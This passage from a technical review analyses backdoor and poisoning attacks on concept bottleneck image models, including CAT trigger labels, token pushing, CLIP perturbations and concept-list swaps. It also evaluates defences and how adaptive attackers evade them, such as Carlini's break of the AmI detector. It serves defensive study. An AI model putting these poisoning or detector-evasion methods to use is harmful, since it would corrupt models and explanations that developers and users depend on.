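For class 104, for instance, Lai and colleagues give success rates of 1.07% for CAT and 0.07% for CAT+. The ConceptGuard table lists 53.02% and 40.42% for that class, which are Lai and colleagues' figures for classes 108 and 112. With the defence, the rates for class 104 were 12.80% and 16.03%. If the 2026 paper's figures are right, the defended model was easier to attack than the undefended one in eight of these nine cases.

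The results also lack two controls. One is a vote among models whose concepts are grouped at random, which would show whether grouping by meaning matters. The other is the trigger's success rate on clean models, which is also missing from the original tests of CAT+.

### What the certificate guarantees

*Guarding the Gate* includes a proof that a small enough trigger can't change the result of the vote. Suppose that without the trigger, N_y models vote for the winning class y and N_k vote for a rival class k. Each concept belongs to exactly one cluster, so a trigger of t concepts can corrupt at most t models. In the worst case, every corrupted model switches from y to k. The original class still wins if

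N_y - t ≥ N_k + t + b

where b is 1 if k would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Rearranging gives

t ≤ (N_y - N_k - b) / 2

which must hold for every rival class.

If all four bird models agree and the attacker's class wins ties, as class 0 always does, the limit is (4 - 0 - 1) / 2 = 1.5, so the guarantee covers a trigger of one concept. If the vote is 3 to 1, the limit is 0.5 and the guarantee covers no trigger. The triggers in the main bird experiment had 20 concepts. Covering them would require at least 41 models that all agreed, with an average of fewer than three of the 116 concepts each.

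In the toy dataset, the guarantee can differ from the outcome. One possible clustering has "red wing" and "long tail" in one cluster, "hooked bill" in another, and "striped breast" and "white throat" in a third. All three models vote "gull" for a normal photograph of a gull, and ties go to "hawk", so the certificate covers one trigger concept.

- The CAT trigger, a striped breast and a white throat, lies within one cluster. It can corrupt only one model, so "gull" still wins by 2 to 1.
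- The CAT+ trigger, a red wing and a hooked bill, touches two clusters. If it corrupts both models, "hawk" wins by 2 to 1.

Both triggers have two concepts, so the certificate covers neither, but the vote withstands one of them. A trigger's effect on the vote depends on how many clusters it corrupts. A 20-concept trigger could not change the result of a unanimous vote if all 20 concepts were in the same cluster.

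The main text of *Guarding the Gate* states that each trigger concept belongs to a different cluster, which is impossible with 20 trigger concepts and four clusters. The proof doesn't need this, since t concepts can't fall into more than t clusters. But the paper doesn't report which clusters the trigger concepts fell into. If they were assigned at random to four equal clusters, the chance that at least one cluster would contain none of them is about 1%. Neither the triggers nor the clusters are random, so the actual chance could be quite different.

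The false class labels are a more serious problem for the proof, which assumes that a model stays the same if its cluster contains no trigger concept. But CAT also relabels the poisoned gulls as hawks, and all the models train on those class labels. In the toy example, the model that learns only about bills has two "hawks" without hooked bills in its training data.

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) proves the same formula for text classifiers, with words in place of concepts, and explicitly addresses this problem. If the attacker changes class labels, its guarantee compares the poisoned model with one trained on the same false class labels but without the trigger. *Guarding the Gate* makes the comparison with the original dataset instead. For the dirty-label attack in its experiments, its theorem can therefore guarantee only that the false concepts do no harm beyond what the false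 class labels already do.

The theorem also treats the test input as a concept vector. But an attacker who alters a photograph changes the input to every model, which can disturb concepts in all the clusters.

For several trigger sizes, Pei and colleagues calculate certified accuracy, the share of test examples that a model is guaranteed to classify correctly. *Guarding the Gate* defines the same measure but reports no values. The drop from 89.68% to 17.16% is therefore a measurement against one attack, and the proof doesn't explain it. The drop may occur because each of the four models receives only part of the trigger, and CAT's smaller triggers usually worked less well.

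An attacker who knew about the defence could approximate its clusters, because the concept names are often public and the clustering method is standard. The attacker could then use CAT+'s scores to pick the five best concepts from each cluster, so that every model would learn a trigger designed for it. Pei and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who knew how it worked, but *Guarding the Gate* reports no such test. A secret, random grouping would be harder to predict, although a trigger of 20 concepts would probably still include concepts from every group.

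Sinha and Zhang describe the vote as a way to detect the poisoned concept. The vote can overrule a corrupted model, but it doesn't identify the trigger or remove the false labels from the data.

### Training methods for accidental errors

Two other methods address accidental labelling errors. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label independently with a fixed probability. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy on CUB fell from 74.3% to 50.4%. False concept labels caused almost all of the loss, while the same rate of random errors in the class labels had little effect.

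Their remedy during training is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for model weights w that keep the loss low even after a small worst-case change e:

minimise over w the largest value of loss(w + e), with the length of e at most ρ.

This raised accuracy under 20% noise by 3.9 percentage points, to 54.2%. It also raised accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, so it appears to be more a general improvement to training than a specific fix for false labels.

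When random errors give a few photographs of gulls the label "striped breast", the correct labels on other gulls counteract them. A backdoor attack such as CAT instead repeats the same false values and always pairs them with the same class, which gives the model a consistent rule to learn. At an injection rate of 10%, CAT overwrites less than 2% of the concept labels, whereas randomly flipping 10% of them lowered the CUB model's accuracy by 16.6 points. Smoother training may remove isolated errors but still keep the rule.

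Park and colleagues also suggest that users correct the concepts with the least certain predictions. This works for accidental mistakes, but if an attacker pushes the trigger's scores close to 0 or 1, they look certain, and the user would check other concepts first.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the concept loss. For each concept during training, the model samples a value from its predicted probabilities and compares it with the label. The loss moves the model towards the label only if the two differ.

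If the model gives the labelled value probability p, the ordinary loss pushes the concept's logit towards the label with strength 1 - p, and the new loss pushes it with average strength (1 - p)². For example, if a poisoned label marks a plain breast as striped and the model gives "striped" a probability of 0.05, the ordinary push is 0.95 and the new one is 0.90, so the false label has almost its full effect. When p reaches 0.6, the strengths are 0.40 and 0.16. The new loss might therefore slow the last stage of memorising a false label, but it does little to slow the first stage.

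Penaloza and colleagues assume that concept labels can be wrong but class labels are always correct. The main version of CAT breaks this assumption because it depends on false class labels. The clean-label version satisfies it, so it would be a more natural test of the new loss. Lai and colleagues cite both papers and argue that protection against random errors often fails against a deliberate attack, but they don't test either method.

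### Checking the labels before training

The simplest audit is to count the examples in each class. On CUB, this would reveal an attack that poisons 2% of the data, because the target species' share would rise from about 0.5% to about 2.5%, five times that of any other species. The attack would be easier to hide in a dataset with few classes, or with classes of very different sizes.

Counting the concepts marked present in each example could also expose CAT. If an ordinary bird has about a tenth of the 116 concepts, or about 12, marking 20 trigger concepts as present raises the total to about 30. CAT+ can mix present and absent values, so the totals for its examples may be closer to normal.

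A more careful audit compares each example's concepts with the usual pattern for its class. In the toy dataset, 22 examples are labelled "hawk" after the attacker poisons two gulls. For each example, the auditor can work out how common each of its concept values is among those 22 and multiply the shares, treating the concepts as independent.

| Example labelled "hawk" | Probability after CAT | Probability after CAT+ |
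|---|---|---|
| Hawk D, genuine | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Gull A, poisoned | 0.0006 | 0.15 |

After CAT, hawk D is almost 500 times as likely as gull A, so the gull would stand out immediately. After CAT+, hawk D is less than three times as likely, because the attacker has given gull A the features of a typical hawk. On CUB, the auditor would also need a trusted description of each species, such as a field guide. Even at an injection rate of 2%, false examples outnumber genuine ones in the target class, so the most common pattern in the data would be the one the attacker added.

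An experiment with text suggests that frequency counts can find some triggers. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) scored each word by how strongly it was associated with the attacker's class. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, the trigger word "Seriously" scored highest, at 2.71, and the next word scored 2.34. The defence then inserted the highest-scoring words into texts from the other class to see which ones changed the model's answer.

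The same count would work on concept values, and CAT's trigger should rise sharply in the ranking because its concepts have little natural connection to the target. CAT+ is harder to detect this way because it selects its trigger with a similar score, so its trigger concepts would rank near the top even in a clean dataset.

Both attacks leave the photographs unchanged, so the most promising audit compares the labels with the images. The auditor could train a classifier on nine tenths of the data, use it to check the class labels of the remaining tenth, and repeat this with a different tenth until every example has been checked. Even at an injection rate of 10%, about 90% of the photographs of each non-target species keep their correct label, so the classifier can still learn what those species look like. If it were right 80% of the time on genuine examples, its predictions would differ from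 about a fifth of their labels and probably from most of the false ones, so the mismatches would be concentrated in the target class.

The auditor could check the concept labels in the same way, because ordinary labelling errors don't usually give hundreds of photographs the same 20 concept values and the same wrong species. Lai and colleagues expect ordinary errors to make malicious ones hard to distinguish, which may be true of errors viewed individually. When they asked experts to pick out poisoned concept lists, they told the experts not to rely on the photographs or class labels. This ruled out the comparisons most likely to reveal the attack.

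A clean-label attack would be harder to find because it leaves every class label correct and every class the same size. The auditor would have to notice that the concept labels don't match the photographs. A person or a reliable concept predictor could do that for a concept such as "striped breast", but it would be much harder for concepts that are difficult to see or that experts often dispute.

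## What changes when concepts come from example images or a vision-language model?

Labelling a hundred concepts in thousands of photographs is expensive, so many developers now build bottlenecks without human concept labels. They still have to define each concept, such as "hooked bill", with either a few dozen example images or the words, and an attacker can tamper with both. Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from tests on components of the bottlenecks rather than complete models.

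### Two constructions

A post-hoc bottleneck starts from a trained image network. Let φ(x) be the values in one of its hidden layers for the image x. For each concept, the developer collects some images that show it and some that don't, and fits a linear classifier on φ to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights form a concept activation vector, v, which points towards images with the concept in the hidden layer's space. The concept score is, up to scaling, v · φ(x), and the developer trains f on these scores. Zhang and colleagues used bottlenecks of this kind, but they altered the test images, not the examples that define the concepts.

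The other construction uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder E_I and a text encoder E_T, which give an image and a fitting description similar vectors. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, several designs take as the score for concept j some variant of

sim(E_I(x), E_T(t_j))

where t_j is the concept's name and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

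In the design known as the label-free bottleneck, CLIP acts only as a teacher. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe four steps:

1. Ask a language model which features identify each class, what people often see around it and which broader categories it belongs to. The answers, after filtering, form the concept list.
2. Compute CLIP's similarity between every training image and every concept name.
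3. Take the hidden layer φ of an image network, which need not be CLIP, and learn weights W so that the scores g(x) = Wφ(x) follow CLIP's similarities across the training images.
4. Train a linear f on the scores.

### Token pushing

In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) attack the example images, which they call tokens. They published a version of the same study at a computer-vision workshop in 2023, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

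The attacker can read and change the images that show the concept, and has a copy of the victim's network or a similar one. For each example x_i, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ_i that minimises

‖φ(x_i + δ_i) - μ‖

without changing any pixel by more than the budget. In the untargeted version, μ is the average of φ over 1,000 random images, so the examples stop resembling the concept. In the targeted version, μ is the average for another concept's examples.

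Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse a simple kind of concept direction that helps explain why this works:

v = average φ of the examples - average φ of the non-examples.

With complete success, the untargeted attack would make both averages represent random images, leaving v as little more than noise, and the targeted attack would make v the other concept's direction under the wrong name. Brown and Kvinge fitted a linear classifier instead of subtracting averages, but Schnoor and colleagues show that the two approaches can give nearly the same direction.

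Suppose the hidden layer has two numbers, one that responds to hooked bills and one that responds to long tails. The hooked-bill examples average (1, 0) and the non-examples (0, 0), so v is (1, 0). A hawk with φ = (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.9 for "hooked bill", and a gull with φ = (0.1, 0.8) scores 0.1. The attacker then pushes the hooked-bill examples towards the long-tail examples until they average (0.1, 0.9). This changes v to (0.1, 0.9), so the hawk scores 0.27 and the gull 0.73. The photographs of the hawk and gull are unchanged, but the model now reports a hooked bill on the gull and none on the hawk.

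### What Brown and Kvinge measured

The attack was tested on two methods that use concept directions. TCAV estimates how much a concept matters to a class. It computes how fast the class score would rise if φ(x) moved in the direction v, and combines the results across all images the model assigns to the class. Faceted feature visualization draws an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, using v to steer the drawing towards a concept.

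The main experiment tested the concept "striped" for the class "zebra". The attack altered 40 striped images by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, the customary limit, and the measurement was repeated with 70 different sets of 50 non-examples. When the attack targeted the layer being measured, the TCAV score fell from 0.69 to 0.29 in one layer and from 0.90 to 0.39 in another. The scores fell by similar amounts when the attack targeted other layers.

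The targeted attack made "corgi" look important for recognising honeycombs. *GCAV* (2025) proposes merging the directions from several layers into one, and repeats the targeted attack. The attack raised the score of "dotted" for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96 in one layer. It raised the average score over all layers by 62% and the merged direction's score by 43%, so merging helped only a little.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact network, because images altered for one network also lowered the "striped" score in a second network and in most of the tested layers of a vision transformer. Visualizing the attacked direction didn't expose the attack, because the visualizations still looked like the original concept, apart from some odd colours.

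Random noise on the example images can cause some of the damage without an attacker. It lowered the TCAV score from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer, though it made almost no difference in two others. For feature visualization, noise did nearly as much as the attack. Brown and Kvinge measured how different the generated images looked, and two clean runs were 0.26 apart. The attacked images were 1.39 and 1.34 from the clean ones, and those made with noisy examples were 1.21 and 1.14 away. The TCAV results are therefore better evidence than the feature visualization results that the attack itself works.

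### From a false direction to a false bottleneck

Brown and Kvinge attacked concept directions for bird attributes such as "needle-shaped bill" in a network trained on bird photographs. A developer could build a post-hoc bottleneck from that network and those directions, but Brown and Kvinge did not test one, so the effect on the bottleneck is an inference. Each concept's score is v · φ(x), so a false direction v would distort that score for every image.

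The predicted class might still be correct. In the example with two hidden numbers, the false "hooked bill" score still separates the hawk (0.27) from the gull (0.73). If the developer trains f after the attack, f can learn that a low score means "hawk". The model would then classify birds accurately but give a false explanation for almost every one. If the developer replaced the examples after training f, the predicted class could change as well.

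The size of the effect is harder to predict, because TCAV uses v to measure the network's sensitivity, while a bottleneck uses v to score images. A direction whose TCAV score has halved may still rank images fairly well. One could measure the effect by building two otherwise identical bottlenecks, one from clean examples and one from attacked examples, and comparing their concept accuracy on unaltered photographs.

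When the example set is small, an attacker needs to alter fewer images to shift the concept direction. If the direction is the difference between the average of the examples and the average of the non-examples, each of 40 examples contributes a fortieth of its side's average. Altering ten of them therefore shifts the direction a quarter as far as altering all 40 by the same amount. The non-examples matter as much as the examples, and developers often pick them almost arbitrarily. Schnoor and colleagues demonstrate a worst-case attack that manipulates a concept direction to push TCAV scores the wrong way. Their attack manipulates hidden activations, so it doesn't show that an attacker could find images with the same effect.

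### Attacks through CLIP

If a bottleneck uses CLIP to score each new image, an attacker can run the erasure attack with CLIP as g. To erase "hooked bill", the attacker changes the pixels to lower the image's similarity to that phrase, and adds a second term to keep the predicted class the same. CLIP's weights are public, so the attacker needs no access to the training data and may only have to guess the concept names.

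Two experiments on CLIP itself suggest that this would work, though neither measured concept scores. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests how well CLIP's image encoders judge visual similarity. One standard encoder was right 87.2% of the time on unaltered images and 0% under attack. After adversarial training, an encoder of the same design scored 90.6% on unaltered images, and 74.3% and 66.1% under two kinds of attack. The attack in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) resembles erasure more closely. It leaves CLIP's answer, "bench", unchanged but moves the heat map that explains it towards the ground.

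A label-free bottleneck may use CLIP only during training, in which case an attack designed for CLIP has to transfer to the network that supplies φ. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP as a surrogate to build attacks on other classifiers. Hiding the classifier's exact labels lowered the attacks' success rate by no more than 5%, so hiding a bottleneck's concept names might not help much either.

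An attacker could also alter the training images so that the model learns the wrong scores from CLIP. The training loss in step 3 standardises each concept's similarities and cubes them, so an image three standard deviations above the average has a value of 27, compared with 1 for an image one standard deviation above. Judging only from the formula, a few images with extreme similarities could strongly influence what the concept means. Some newer designs ask a vision-language model whether each concept is present in a training image. If an altered image makes that model answer wrongly, the attacker has poisoned a concept label without access to the labels.

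CLIP could also contain a backdoor before the developer downloads it. *C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary concept as the trigger. The attacker scores all the training images for a concept such as "water" and relabels the top 1% as the target class, leaving the pictures unchanged. In the paper's illustration, the model then classifies a duck on water as a boat. Unlike the CAT trigger, this one occurs naturally in photographs.

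Hu and colleagues suggest a label-free bottleneck as one tool for choosing the images, but the model they attack is an ordinary classifier on top of CLIP. They train the encoder and the classification layer together, and the attacker controls the training. A developer who built a bottleneck on the encoder would discard the classification layer, and perhaps part of the backdoor with it. If the backdoor survived in the encoder, an image of a duck on water might also receive the concept scores of a boat, and the explanation would match the wrong answer.

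### Tampering with the concept list

The simplest attack on a list is to swap two names on the user's screen after training. In the toy model, the hawk with scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) has a red wing and a hooked bill. If the attacker swaps the names "hooked bill" and "long tail", the screen shows a red wing and a long tail. f receives the same numbers as before, so every predicted class stays the same and no accuracy test can reveal the swap.

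An attacker can also change the concept names before training, which changes what g learns. Accuracy may again fail to reveal the attack, since *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that leakage can make these models accurate even with irrelevant or random concepts. The paper also proposes a score for how well a concept list suits a dataset. Such a score might flag irrelevant words, but it couldn't detect two swapped names, because the list would contain the same concepts.

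Lai, Hu and colleagues made the closest measurement on a complete bottleneck, though they tested accidental changes rather than deliberate ones. They had a language model replace 10% of the words in the concept list with synonyms. Across four image collections, the vector of concept scores from a label-free bottleneck changed by 19% to 23% of its original length. The class scores changed by 8% to 13% on three of the collections and by 34% on CUB. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on all four. An attacker who chose the words deliberately could presumably do more damage, and a developer who monitored accuracy would have little warning.

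The synonyms may not have caused the whole change. Random noise too faint to see, with a spread of 0.001, changed the concept scores by 14% to 17% when added to the images. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained on the same list may also differ, and comparing them would show how much of the change comes from the synonyms. Lai, Hu and colleagues also propose a training method that reduced the change on CUB from 23% to about 1%, but they tested it on random changes, not on attacks.

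### Concepts that a model finds by itself

A developer could use the features of a sparse autoencoder as the concepts of a bottleneck. The autoencoder splits a network's hidden activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It needs no example images or list of names for the concepts, and people or other models name the features afterwards.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoder features in language models by changing a single token (a word or part of a word). In the main experiment, the attack switched over 60% of the chosen features on or off. When the aim was to switch features off, it succeeded for about 90%. The attack consistently failed to activate the features that were least active on the original text, probably because many of them never activate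 on any input.

The language model's own activations seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on them to detect broad concepts, such as whether a request is harmful. After the attack, these classifiers missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The attacks targeted only the autoencoder features, so this result may not mean that concept directions are sturdier. An attack aimed at the linear classifiers could do much more damage. The experiments used text, so the rates may not apply to an image bottleneck.

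### How much work the attacker has to do

CUB has about 1.3 million concept labels, and its standard training set has about 6,000 photographs. To poison 2% of those photographs with a trigger of 20 concepts, an attacker has to overwrite about 2,400 concept labels and 120 class labels. Token pushing needs 40 slightly altered images for one concept, or 800 for 20 concepts.

| Target | What the attacker changes | Closest measurement |
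|---|---|---|
| Human labels | About 2,400 concept labels and 120 class labels | Backdoor success on a bottleneck model |
| Example images | About 40 images per concept | TCAV and feature visualization |
| Concept list | A few words | Random synonyms in a label-free bottleneck |
| CLIP at test time | The pixels of one image | CLIP's similarity judgements and heat maps |

The counts don't reflect the skill or access each attack requires. Changing labels or a concept list takes only a text editor, while token pushing requires a suitable network and some computation. The attacks also differ in their effects. Poisoned labels can make the model predict a class the attacker chose when the trigger appears, whereas altered examples falsify a concept for every image but don't let the attacker choose the class.

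Altered examples can also spread. Brown and Kvinge point out that researchers often store concept examples centrally and reuse them many times. If an attacker altered 40 images in a shared collection, every developer who later used them to define "striped" could get a false direction.

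## Does a readable concept layer help a defender notice an attack?

A readable concept layer lets a defender make two comparisons that an ordinary classifier doesn't allow. A person can compare the predicted concepts with the image, for example by looking at whether the bird has a hooked bill. A person or a program can also compare the concepts with the predicted class, for example by checking whether that species normally has a hooked bill. Researchers have tried versions of both comparisons, mostly on other kinds of model.

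### Names instead of heat maps

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, argue that attacks should be easier to notice in a concept bottleneck model than in a prototype network, which explains its answers with pictures instead of words. A prototype network stores patches of training images and highlights the parts of a new image that resemble them, such as a wing that looks like a stored wing.

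Explanations that match parts of an image to stored patches can fail badly. In one experiment, researchers replaced a bird classifier's stored patches with patches from photographs of cars. The best of three models still identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% with bird patches, even though its explanations now matched birds to car parts. In another experiment, they planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network, trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. They trained the model to change its answer when a trigger, a small patch in a corner of the image, appeared, but to keep its explanation nearly the same. This disguised backdoor changed the answer for 75% to 91% of the triggered images, depending on the network and the dataset.

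Baniecki and Biecek expect such a backdoor to be much easier to discover if the model names its concepts. A doctor can check whether a lesion has a named feature, such as an irregular border, but can't tell from a highlighted patch of skin what the model found there. This is a prediction, since they didn't attack any concept bottleneck model. They also wrote that nobody had yet studied backdoors in these models, although Lai's team had posted the first version of CAT in 2024.

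The prediction is reasonable for attacks that change a concept reading, as long as the person can judge that concept from the image. It doesn't cover an attacker who controls training and copies the PIP-Net disguise. Because the label predictor f uses the exact concept scores, the attacker could train the model to change the class when the patch appears without changing any concept reading.

Sridhar predicts the opposite for medicine, where attacks on concepts would be harder to detect because the wrong diagnosis looks clinically plausible. But a doctor who also looks at the lesion could still see the irregular border that the model missed.

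### A test with reviewers

The evidence that people can't spot an attack comes from a small study by Lai and colleagues. They mixed 30 concept lists that contained a backdoor trigger with 30 clean ones, all from CUB, and asked three computer-vision experts to find the attacked lists. They gave the same task to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and ran it three times.

They report precision, recall and F1 for each reviewer. The counts in this table follow from those scores. The last row shows the result of flagging everything.

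| Reviewer | Attacked lists flagged, of 30 | Clean lists flagged, of 30 | Correct answers, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 | 29 | 31 | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 8 | 9 | 29 | 0.340 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 2 | 29 | 0.061 |
| GPT-4V, run 1 | 26 | 30 | 26 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4V, run 2 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4V, run 3 | 29 | 30 | 29 | 0.652 |
| Flag everything | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.667 |

Flagging all 60 lists would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.667. The best expert scored 0.674 by flagging 59 of them. The experts' F1 scores differed widely, but all three were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing. They knew that exactly half of the lists contained the trigger, yet one flagged almost all of them and another almost none.

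The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability. Someone who guessed on 60 lists would get between 23 and 37 right about 95% of the time, so an expert with a true accuracy of 60% could easily look like a guesser. Three experts also can't represent doctors or birdwatchers, who know their subject better than a computer-vision researcher does.

A more serious limitation is the instruction not to rely on the photograph or class label that came with each list. The study therefore tests whether an attacked list looks odd by itself, not the comparison with the image that Baniecki and Biecek had in mind. One expert reported focusing on the relationship between concepts and images anyway, and complained that many of the records were mislabelled.

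GPT-4V did receive the photographs, and it flagged all 30 clean lists in every run. Accidental labelling errors may explain this, since the labels of individual CUB photographs contain many of them and the published prompt includes no example of a clean list. Image models have improved a lot since GPT-4V's release in 2023, so its failure is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

Lai and colleagues argue that an attacked list doesn't stand out because rare combinations of attributes also occur in nature. That may be true of one list, but if the trigger covered 20 concepts, as in their main experiments, all 30 attacked lists had the same values for those 20. A short program could find this pattern by comparing the lists, especially for CAT, which marks 20 usually absent concepts as present. A defender could do the same with a log of concept vectors from a model in use, although an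 attacker who used the backdoor only once would leave no repetition.

### Checking the concepts against the class

A program can automate the comparison between concepts and class:

1. Use trusted data to work out which concepts are usually present in each class.
2. For a new image, take the predicted class and the concept readings.
3. Count the readings that contradict the usual pattern for that class.
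4. Flag the image if the count reaches a limit that few ordinary images reach.

Suppose hawks usually have a red wing and a hooked bill, and gulls usually have only a long tail. The check then gives these results for the toy attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Predicted class | Concepts read as present | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a hawk's bill | hawk | red wing | 1 |
| Confound a hawk's concepts | hawk | red wing, long tail | 2 |
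| Change a hawk's class but keep its readings | gull | red wing, hooked bill | 3 |
| CAT trigger on a gull | hawk | long tail, striped breast, white throat | 5 |
| CAT+ trigger on a gull | hawk | red wing, hooked bill, long tail | 1 |
| Change a hawk's concepts and class together | gull | long tail | 0 |

Checking whether the concept readings fit the predicted class can expose an attack that changes the class but keeps the readings. The check can't help if both classes usually have the same concepts and the label predictor f separates them only by small differences in the concept scores, so an attacker would choose a closely related species as the new class. An attack that changes the concepts and the class together can also leave no contradiction between them.

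The check works best where each class has fixed concepts, as on ConceptMNIST. CUB also has one fixed pattern per species if the developer uses majority-vote labels, but g makes mistakes even on unaltered photographs. With the 3% concept error that Koh and colleagues reported, g misreads about three of the 112 concepts in each unaltered photograph. If those mistakes were independent, flagging photographs with seven or more contradictions would falsely flag about 5% of unaltered ones. Erasing one concept adds one contradiction, which would raise the chance of a flag only to about 12%.

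A confounding attack would be much easier to catch. Sinha and colleagues' attack on their joint bird model replaced about seven of 11 present concepts with false ones, which adds about 14 contradictions. But their model already made about 15 mistakes per photograph, so the limit would have to be much higher than seven, which would make a single erasure very hard to detect.

If a concept varies within a class, as the findings in the knee X-rays do, a false reading of it may not conflict with anything else the defender sees. A false reading could also do more harm in the X-rays than in the other datasets.

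The defender must get the usual patterns from a source the attacker hasn't touched, as with an audit of the training labels, because patterns computed from poisoned data could include the trigger.

### Rules between labels

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested a more flexible check on networks that assign several labels to each image. They wrote down rules that connect the labels, such as "an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird", and turned each rule into a penalty. For this rule, the penalty is

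flies × lays eggs × (1 - bird)

where each word stands for the network's score for that label. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. If the bird score were 0.95, the penalty would be only 0.04. The method adds up the penalties and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that it rejected at most about 10% of ordinary validation images.

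The researchers tested rejecting images whose predicted labels broke the rules, using datasets of animals, everyday objects and objects with labelled parts. Against an attacker who didn't know the rules, rejection clearly improved the results on all three datasets. It helped least with the everyday objects, where the rules only linked each class to a broader category. The altered images often received a wrong class and the matching wrong category, which broke no rule. On the animals, more rules gave better protection, and the check still helped when the researchers made a few rules wrong.

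An attacker who knows the rules can add the total penalty to the loss and search for a perturbation that keeps the penalty low. Melacci and colleagues also tested this attack and found that the check helped much less. They note that such an attacker always escapes detection if the perturbation budget is large enough. They consider it an open question how easily an attacker could guess the rules. For birds it would be easy, because an attacker could work them out from a field guide.

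Erasure attacks can exploit a weakness in the penalty formula. If the score for "flies" is 0, the penalty is 0 whatever the other scores are. A rule such as "a bird with a hooked bill is a hawk" therefore can't detect that an attack has erased the hooked bill. The defender needs the reverse rule, "a hawk has a hooked bill", which becomes impractical if hawks vary.

Melacci and colleagues also warn that their method works poorly when the labels agree even on unusual images. Their networks predicted the animal and its attributes side by side, so an attack on the animal label could leave the attributes unchanged. The warning applies especially to a concept bottleneck model, because f computes the class from the concepts. If an attacker lowers the score for "irregular border" until f predicts "benign", the concept and the class already agree. A defender could train a separate network to predict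 the concepts and compare its predictions with g's, but perturbations made for one network often work on another.

Later work made both the check and the attack easier to automate. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) learned the rules from clean data, so no expert had to write them, and used them in the same rejection test. This significantly raised a classifier's accuracy under attack. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) built an attack from a hierarchy of labels in which a bicycle is a wheeled vehicle and a wheeled vehicle is a vehicle. An ordinary attack that removes "bicycle" can leave "vehicle" with nothing to support it, which a consistency check can catch. The new attack works out which other labels have to change and removes them all together. It remained effective, and its predictions passed the check. *Semantic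 Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood, 2024) developed the idea further, because trying to hold all the other labels fixed makes an attack less effective. An attacker could apply the same method to bird concepts, for example by removing "red wing" and "red feathers" together.

### A face detector and its defeat

The closest precedent for a detector based on readable attributes comes from face recognition. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, assumed that a network recognises an ordinary photograph from features such as the eyes and nose, while an adversarial image works through neurons that no person could interpret. Their detector, AmI, tries to separate the two kinds of neuron:

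1. Replace the nose in a photograph with noses from other people, and record which neurons change most.
2. Paste the original nose onto other faces, and record which neurons barely change.
3. Treat the neurons on both lists as the nose neurons, and repeat this for the other features.
4. Build a second copy of the network that strengthens these neurons and weakens the rest.
5. Run each new photograph through both networks, and reject it if they name different people.

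Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of the altered images across seven kinds of attack and wrongly rejected 9.91% of ordinary photographs. An earlier detector caught 55% and wrongly rejected 23.3%.

Carlini (2019) replied a few months later in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* Carlini altered photographs to fool the original network with high confidence, ignoring the detector while making them. A photograph passed if the second network named the same wrong person; otherwise, Carlini chose another wrong person at random and tried again. This eventually worked for every photograph, and AmI detected none of the final images. The attack took a median of 25 attempts and changed each pixel by at most 0.01.

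The two results can both be true. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 3%, so AmI still rejected about 97% of attempts. A high detection rate offers little protection if the attacker can test images in private and submit only one that passes. The attacker needs a copy of the detector, or at least a way to see its decisions, to do this.

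Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) continued the dispute in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They could reproduce the original detection rates only by changing a setting that controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. For one kind of adversarial patch, AmI caught 19% of images at the default value of 60 and the reported 97% at a value of 8. Other attacks needed different values. They then recreated Carlini's attack and found that a value of 5 detected every image that AmI had missed at 60.

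This doesn't show that the detector works. The attack had selected those images because they passed at the old setting, so a fair test would have the attack select images again at the new setting. Ma and colleagues didn't run that test or report a false alarm rate for a setting of 5. A defender also can't choose a different setting for each attack without knowing in advance which attack to expect.

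The AmI detector relied on guesses about which neurons represented which features, which a concept bottleneck model makes unnecessary. But a detector built on the concept layer would face the same attacker as AmI, who could keep trying until the concepts and the class looked consistent with each other.

### Newer detectors

*Concept-SAE* (2025) uses the uncertainty of the concept scores as a warning sign. It treats each score p as a probability and measures its entropy, which for a single concept is

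-p log₂ p - (1 - p) log₂(1 - p).

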